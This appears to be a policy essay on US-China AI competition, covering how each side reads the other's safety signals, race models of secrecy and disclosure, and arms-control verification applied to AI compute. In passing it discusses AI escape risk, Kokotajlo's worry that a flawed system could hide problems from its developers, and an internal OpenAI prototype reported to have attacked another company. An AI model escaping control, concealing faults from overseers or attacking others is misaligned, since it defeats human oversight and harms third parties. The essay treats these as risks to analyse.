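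Comments on his blog and on the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive. Some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang finds this worrying because Chinese technologists know their American counterparts better than most people in China do. Until recently, they thought both groups shared the same hopes for technology and practical interest in business.

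By contrast, Zhang says that political analysts in Beijing read the same American papers and social media as experts in Washington, but look at company finances and opinion polls to explain what Americans do. They also expect to find a coordinated plan against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. She does not reject their methods, but thinks the analysts often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans disagree. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead because he believes in democracy and expects AI to bring enormous power. The man could hardly believe that this was the whole explanation.

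Zhang's observation shows a limit of costly-signal theory. A rival can judge how much the other side gave up only if it understands what that side values. An employee who resigns over safety usually gives up pay, which should make the warning more believable than a company's essay. However, according to Zhang, the news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic frightened many Americans but met with scepticism in China.

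### How far these readings represent the Chinese state

None of these texts is a government decision. Liu wrote for himself, and people who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample even of Chinese engineers. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. The post was still online five days later, and a state-owned business outlet had covered it sympathetically. This suggests the authorities tolerated his view, but not that they shared it.

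The official record is much shorter. In another essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about it. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", and called on all parties to develop AI for everyone's benefit. He gave no view on whether AI development should slow down.

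State media went further. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on a slowdown while trying to widen the lead over China. It also cites the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian, who thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Global Times is a nationalist paper and had reason to choose experts who agreed with it.

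*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that, beyond the official response, many people in China's technology and policy circles questioned Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown was feasible. But some influential policy experts said in conversations that they were increasingly worried about advanced AI and interested in slowing it.

Their timeline offers a rough test of what provoked Beijing. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond officially until September, when Amodei combined the idea with measures against China. His essay also attracted more attention and appeared 12 days before a planned summit, which may also explain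 the response. Still, the official criticism was mostly about how Americans described China, with little about slowing down.

### American readings of Chinese proposals

Some American analysts are equally suspicious of Chinese calls for restraint. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research organisation, gives two reasons why China would want limits on AI. The first is that China plans to cheat, because it knows that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

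Dodge and Hochberg apply this to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. They see it as a way to speed the flow of technology to China, slow the country leading in AI and let Beijing write the rules. They recommend that the United States refuse such agreements, restrict China's access to technology and develop AI as fast as possible.

People who doubt China's good faith rely mainly on its record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. That record is a good reason to demand verification, but it doesn't show that Chinese officials are pretending to fear an accident. They could fear one even if China is behind in AI. TC260's September framework gives Chinese developers guidance on loss of control, which would be unnecessary if the only purpose were to slow Americans. But the guidance is not binding, so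 Beijing gave up little by issuing it.

Anthropic also discounts Chinese statements. In *2028*, it suggests that Chinese officials and state media are probably trying to influence American policymakers when they call American chip controls futile. It notes that Chinese executives say the controls hurt, and it trusts them more, presumably because they gain less from saying so.

### What could prove each side wrong

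Both readings have some basis, since American companies would profit from limits on Chinese competitors, and a country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown. But people on each side can use their reading to explain away most of what the other side does. A suspicious American can take China's refusal to sign a treaty as a sign that it wants to race, and its agreement as a sign that it expects an advantage. A suspicious Chinese observer can dismiss an American company's warnings of danger as lobbying, and its reassurances as an attempt to protect sales.

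Only an act that damages the interest in question could settle the matter:

| | Chinese reading of American warnings | American reading of Chinese proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected motive | To protect a lead and sales | To slow the leader, then cheat |
| Fact that supports it | The warnings come with requests to restrict Chinese companies | China is behind in advanced models and chips |
| Fact that fits it poorly | Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview | Beijing did not publicly endorse the slowdown calls of June and July |
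| Act that would refute it | An American developer delays its next model even though Chinese companies use the time to catch up | China lets foreign inspectors check limits on its best laboratories, and keeps to the limits if it draws level |

Amodei partly explained why the American act is unlikely when he wrote in his September essay that the size of the American lead limits how far the United States can slow down. On that view, the United States could later give up some of its lead for the sake of safety. A company or government that held this view could say in advance how many months it would give up, and under what conditions. Amodei's November 2026 plan for binding rules on American laboratories is a step in that direction. China could reply by accepting inspections now, while it is behind and has more weaknesses to hide.

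Beijing's rejection of the September essay is poor evidence either way. A government that wanted to slow the leader might have welcomed a call for a slowdown, but the essay also called for measures to keep China behind, which almost any Chinese government would have opposed. Americans would learn more from China's answer to a slowdown proposal without such measures.

### Withheld releases as signals

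Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding Mythos Preview from general sale. By Kydd's reasoning, this reassures a rival only if a company with bad intentions would not have done the same, so its effect depends on which bad intention the rival suspects.

The lost sales are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic cares only about money. They are not conclusive, because describing a model as too dangerous to sell can make its developer look more important. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that a company seen as strategic infrastructure gains political influence and a higher valuation. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) likewise set Anthropic's promises to humanity beside its plans for a record stock market listing.

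Withholding the model does little to reassure anyone who suspects that Anthropic wants American dominance. Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories keep up partly through distillation, and they cannot easily distil a model they cannot use. A developer that wanted only to preserve the American lead would therefore also have had good reason to withhold it. Even Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to stay ahead, describe the result as "a privileged class of defenders".

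The government's order in June hurt Anthropic more, since it had to switch off its newest models worldwide. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese laboratories, already cheaper, could now also present themselves as more reliable. But Anthropic was obeying an order, so the loss is weak evidence of its intentions. Chinese officials learned more about the US government, which had been willing to harm a leading American company to keep foreigners from using its models.

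To ease the fear of dominance, a developer would have to give up some of the capability. For example, it could use a withheld model to find flaws in software used mainly by Chinese banks and hospitals and report them to the people who can fix them, though Washington might well forbid this. A company that cared mostly about accidents would lose little by reporting the flaws, but one that wanted to help its government attack China would be giving away the flaws it needed.

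## How secrecy that protects a lead looks like recklessness

A developer that publishes less reveals less about its power and methods. But its rival then has to guess, and from outside, a developer hiding a lead looks much the same as one hiding poor safeguards.

### Secrecy about achievements and secrecy about techniques

A project keeps its *achievements* secret when it hides that a system exists, what it can do or how soon the next one will be ready. It keeps its *techniques* secret when it hides how it builds and controls the system. Techniques include training methods and a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which anyone would need to run a copy. The Manhattan Project hid both its achievements and its techniques until August 1945. After Hiroshima the world knew what an atomic bomb could do, but the United States still tried to protect the details of how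 to build one. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice in December 2026, when they announced their cryptographic findings but withheld their methods.

Secrecy about achievements mainly increases a rival's fear of dominance. The rival cannot estimate s (the chance of a critical capability) or D (the harm from dominance) in the earlier formula, so a cautious government will plan for high values of both.

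Secrecy about techniques mainly increases a rival's fear of catastrophe, because a rival that cannot see how a developer controls its system has little basis for estimating p, the chance of an escape. Secrecy also makes catching up harder, which can prolong the rival's fear of dominance.

A developer that publishes no safety report leaves its rival guessing about s and p at the same time.

### What a rival can infer from silence

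An illustration with invented numbers shows how much silence can reveal. Suppose a rival thinks that 30 percent of developers are reckless, and that reckless developers stay silent about their safety tests 90 percent of the time. If careful developers stay silent half the time, then out of 100 developers, 27 reckless ones and 35 careful ones will be silent. The chance that a silent developer is reckless is 27 out of 62, or about 44 percent. The result depends heavily on how careful developers usually behave:

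| How often careful developers stay silent | Chance that a silent developer is reckless | Chance that a developer that publishes is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |

Silence is most damning where disclosure is normal. Where careful developers are as silent as reckless ones, it reveals nothing.

A rival can easily misjudge what is normal in another country. An American analyst who is used to system cards might assume that careful developers stay silent only 10 percent of the time. If the true figure in China is 90 percent, the analyst will put the chance that a silent Chinese developer is reckless at 79 percent when it should still be 30 percent.

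A developer might say that it is silent to protect its lead. A rival that believes this has less reason to suspect recklessness, but it also learns that the developer has something worth protecting. The explanation therefore eases fear of catastrophe and deepens fear of dominance, much as a good safety report does.

### Late and missing reports in the United States

Disclosure is now common enough among American developers that people notice when it is missing. Google and OpenAI had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that the promise set no deadline. But for weeks, outsiders could not tell whether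 Google had tested Gemini for dangerous abilities, even though Google had warned that its models might soon pose a severe cybersecurity risk.

Transparency indexes show that such gaps were common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But most of the companies scored in both editions also fell, including OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29.

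Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. They usually published some results on their models' abilities and risks, but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. But xAI and the image developer Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduced them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

A newer index concentrates on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Two of its six categories are directly relevant:

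| Company | Home country | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C+ | B− |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D |
| xAI | United States | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | D− |

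The gap between the top three companies and the rest is wider than any gap between countries. The information-sharing grade also depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and joined voluntary schemes such as the European Union's code of practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so their low grades partly reflect how little they deal with Western organisations, which is weak evidence of how carefully they test.

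### What Chinese developers publish

The research company SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes years when such reports were rare everywhere, and many of the models were probably minor versions, given how many the nine companies released.

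The developers may also have tested their models privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. It works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Careful Chinese developers probably stay silent very often, so a Chinese developer's silence is weak evidence of recklessness.

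Chinese achievements are easier to judge because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreigners can test them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026.

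Tests like these cover only the models that developers choose to release. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that China had very good systems in private, and thought it arrogant for Americans to assume otherwise. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes him and reports sharply different estimates of the American lead. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, while a Stanford report suggested that Chinese models had nearly closed the gap in quality. With the lead this uncertain, Americans who already fear Chinese dominance can easily imagine that China is hiding better systems.

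DeepSeek recently became more open about its procedures. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety tests.
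- **L2:** The model at least matches the best open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further and apply strict safeguards.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the best of those controlled models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits.

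DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights for models in the top two tiers. DeepSeek tests these models without the filters it uses in its own services, because the filters don't come with the weights. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports these details and cautions that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

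The policy describes what DeepSeek intends to do but not what its tests have found, so it offers only modest reassurance about accidents. The most careful decision DeepSeek could make under the policy is to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, but American officials would then lose their best way to measure it. They may conclude that DeepSeek has reached the frontier, which might increase American fear of dominance.

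### The unpublished American framework

Governments keep secrets about safety too. In 2026 the White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, but did not plan to publish the details. It asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reported. Critics pointed out that the United States does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

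A Semafor columnist thought the critics had misunderstood the problem, since nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe. He believed the real purpose was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and that this head start was worth keeping private because it could be valuable for both attack and defence.

A Chinese official could find either explanation alarming. If the framework is a serious safety review, secrecy prevents outsiders from judging its standards or learning whether it covers loss of control. If its purpose is a head start, the framework gives American agencies 30 days to study a powerful hacking tool before anyone else can buy it. The White House could keep the test tasks secret but publish which risks it tests for and what happens when a model fails. This could ease some of the concern about accidents, but American agencies would keep their head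 start.

The government has already delayed one release in this way. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The public version followed on 9 July.

### Models that outsiders never see

Developers also use models internally that they have not released or even announced. The public learned of the unnamed OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in only because it attacked another company. A foreign government that learns of one such model by accident has good reason to suspect there are others.

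Secrecy about internal models also makes a developer's restraint less reassuring. According to the same Chinese report on DeepSeek, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January for safety reasons. Such delays could reassure Beijing because they give Chinese companies time to catch up. But Beijing cannot see whether OpenAI stopped, or whether Anthropic is making progress by other means.

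### Why knowing less can make a race safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the best-known formal argument for secrecy about achievements. They model a race between teams that want to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety.
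3. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is roughly the ratio of D to L in the earlier formula, so the original values of 60 and 100 would give an enmity of about 0.6.

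The maximum µ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that gives up all its precautions adds one point to its score, which is a large advantage when µ is 1 and a smaller one when µ is 4. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
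| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes more risk the narrower its lead. It sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When µ is large, it is less common for every team to be weak than for the top two to be close in capability.

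The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

### When information helps

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their parameter m, called *decisiveness*, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). A state that leads by half a point has a 73 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 99 percent chance when m is 10.

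They find that information has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from taking risks. States that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6. It is safer when m is below 6, so the argument for secrecy about achievements no longer holds there.

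Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages" but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. In the satellite race, the United States sped up because it learned about Soviet progress. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed Americans that the Soviet programme was further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite programme new priority.

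These cases show how the two effects could work, but they do not test the model. Khrushchev also made the missile race worse by bluffing, whereas a developer that says nothing is not bluffing.

It is unclear which effect would be stronger between the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, as each new language model largely does. That favours secrecy if the two countries are close. If one is far ahead, openness could persuade the other to stop taking risks to catch up. Since experts disagree about the size of the American lead, a government cannot be sure which effect publishing its capabilities will have.

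### Protection against theft

Secrecy about techniques is easier to defend. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its full capability without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Theft could also make the original developer less careful. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, a leader with a gap of 0.8 and an enmity of 1 accepts a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a theft halves the gap and the leader finds out, it accepts a 60 percent chance.

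This argument does not cover everything a developer might want to hide. A thief gains little from knowing that a developer tested for loss of control, or from knowing who decides whether to stop a release.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, used to think that openness about advanced AI was dangerous. He expected openness to start an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he explains why he changed his mind.

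He expects the first developer of AGI to keep it secret for months for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the checkers' concerns to take seriously, and would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak.

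Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably miss something. Some failures lead a system to hide the problem from its developers, and one such failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than they are. Even if the system worked perfectly, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power. In his view, secrecy about achievements therefore worsens both dangers, as well as the rival's fear of them.

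He also came to doubt that secrecy slows rivals down. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can whatever a developer announces, and that the Chinese Communist Party will find out about a secret project. He notes that Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo would let developers keep the weights secret but have them publish their best internal test scores and a *safety case*, a document that argues why the system is safe enough. At least 10,000 outside researchers would also get closely monitored access to the models the developers use internally. He thinks this could multiply the number of people looking for faults by 10 to 1,000. He is not certain he is right, and is less sure of these proposals than of the dangers they address.

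### Where the two sides differ

Both sides can agree to keep weights secret. Their main disagreement is about achievements, and it rests on several different assumptions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a team decides how careful to be after learning how its rivals are doing. Kokotajlo assumes the rivals are already racing at nearly full speed, so news of a breakthrough changes little. The American space programme sped up after Sputnik, which is evidence against his assumption. It would be more convincing for a race in which both sides had already committed most of the chips and researchers they could get.

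The race model assumes that a team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and needs no outside help to reduce it, whereas Kokotajlo's argument depends on developers misjudging that risk. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which supports him on this point.

In the race model, teams also cannot respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed at any moment, and both are at risk when the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. When the danger is moderate, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Holding back becomes harder if they can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh study companies but think their results might also apply to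 the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when disaster is likely enough, each company would prefer to stop if the other did too. But if they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop first. Information is therefore most useful when it lets each company see that the other is holding back. It is most dangerous when rivals use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety.

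The delay matters because it may be as long as the lead. Kokotajlo guesses that developers typically announce a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. If the American lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimated, it might double before a Chinese government that relied on public information noticed that an American developer had broken a promise to slow down.

The value of secrecy depends on how well it works against spies. If a secret stays hidden, it may keep a rival from racing harder. If Chinese intelligence learns what an American model can do but not how carefully its developer tests it, secrecy has hidden only the evidence that might have eased China's fear of an accident.

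## Why inspections that build confidence also expose secrets

Inspections are a possible compromise if silence alarms a rival and publication helps it. A state lets a few inspectors check a specific promise, and the rest of the world learns only whether the state kept it. But inspectors see more than they came to check, and some of it may help their own government in a later conflict. Political scientists call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements it studies.

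### Coe and Vaynman's theory

Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm than by running an arms race, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove the doubt by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it:

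1. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. If it refuses, the watcher has to rely on spies and satellites.
2. The first state then decides whether to cheat. An attempt costs money and may not produce a weapon.
3. The watcher has some chance of noticing the attempt, and inspectors raise that chance.
4. A watcher that discovers cheating can end the deal, build up its own forces or attack. What its inspectors have learned makes an attack or a build-up more effective.

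A deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency: the watcher must be likely enough to notice cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the condition is:

[q + t(1 − q)] × R ≥ qG − c

- q is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the watcher can react.
- t is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
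- R is the most the deal can offer the first state for keeping its promise. It comes from what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- G is what the new weapon would gain the first state, compared with being caught and punished.
- c is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The lowest value of t that satisfies the condition is t-min.

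The second requirement is security, which means inspections must not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the deal. The highest value of t that meets this requirement is t-max. If spies and satellites alone can't provide t-min, a deal is possible only when t-min is no higher than t-max.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily a deal can become impossible. Suppose R is 16, G is 50 and c is 2, and inspections become unsafe once they would catch more than 60 percent of attempts. If q is 0.2, t-min is about 38 percent, so any inspection system that catches between 38 and 60 percent of attempts is both convincing and safe. If the technology becomes quicker to build and q rises to 0.3, t-min rises to about 73 percent. No inspection system is then both convincing and safe, even though both states would still prefer a deal.

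The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was keeping its promise, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Researchers therefore look for technical ways to limit what inspectors learn.

### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

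Iraq is their clearest case of failure. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

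Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections inside them. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". States can refuse inspections to hide weakness as well as strength, so a country that is behind in AI may also have reason to refuse them.

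The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how rivals can agree on limited inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, even at a breakfast cereal factory. The two sides agreed to more limited measures, including monitoring at the gates of one missile factory in each country, and set an end date for inspections. At the Soviet factory, an American sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both governments accepted the deal, although American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

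These cases support the theory but do not separate the effect of the trade-off from other causes. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said and wrote, and officials can cite spying as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks could block agreements only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them were unsafe.

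### Missile silos and biotechnology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors need more access when it is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The same access reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

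| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, which states mostly monitored with their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: nuclear material, which requires intrusive inspections | "Dead zone": biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missiles and space rockets, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated bases, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres.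 The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had become easier to recognise. Both changes reduced the need for inspectors.

Biotechnology is a much harder case. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand beside valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector has to look closely to learn what the fermenter is for, and doing so reveals the company's methods.

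The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but still has no standing verification system. States negotiated over one but disagreed about commercial secrets, export controls and research on defending against biological attack. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that the United States gave up a chance to inspect Russian sites in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own defensive research, even after discovering that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret weapons programme. The technology made agreement harder, but so did governments' choices about which secrets mattered most.

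Nuclear power shows that states will accept intrusive inspections of a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, provided the technology is separate from everything else. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet spies among the inspectors would steal the nuclear industry's trade secrets, but they did not mention wider military risks.

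### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections in principle, they have to decide how many are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification, Daley (2026) points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

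Science could not settle how many inspections would be enough. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits give them a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven give them 14 percent. Better instruments would improve both figures by ruling out some of the tremors. But instruments cannot measure whether a 6 or 14 percent chance is enough to deter a cheater, or whether one undetected test would matter. More visits would also give spies more opportunities. According to an American government paper from 1963, Soviet leaders were mainly worried about inspectors finding targets for an attack.

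Both sides of the American debate could find technical support. A state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording as well as the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

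### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, is somewhat more hopeful because he looks at the computing clusters that train the most advanced models. A cluster with thousands of chips needs a large building, a lot of power and constant cooling, so it is much easier to find than a fermenter. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is usable today, but it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

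Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China on declaring training runs. Any run that used more than a set amount of computing power would be illegal unless the country declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A joint office would compare these with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask to visit if something looked wrong. Neither side would have to stop developing AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

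This design avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The limit covers all large runs, so inspectors need to know how big a run is but not whether its purpose is military. The cost is that military sites fall under the agreement too, and a single cluster may serve companies, scientists, spies and soldiers. Daley lists the data that inspectors might request and the secrets that the data could expose, which match up roughly as follows:

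| Data requested | What it helps to check | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Whether the site can exceed the limit | How much computing power the state could mobilise, and how fast |
| Connections between chips | Whether the chips can train one large model together | Bottlenecks that a saboteur could attack |
| Chip use over time | Whether an undeclared run took place | How often the laboratory experiments and how often its equipment fails |
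| Network traffic | Whether a run was split between sites | Which other facilities, including military ones, the cluster serves |
| The training workload | Whether the run matches its declaration | Training methods that the laboratory keeps secret |

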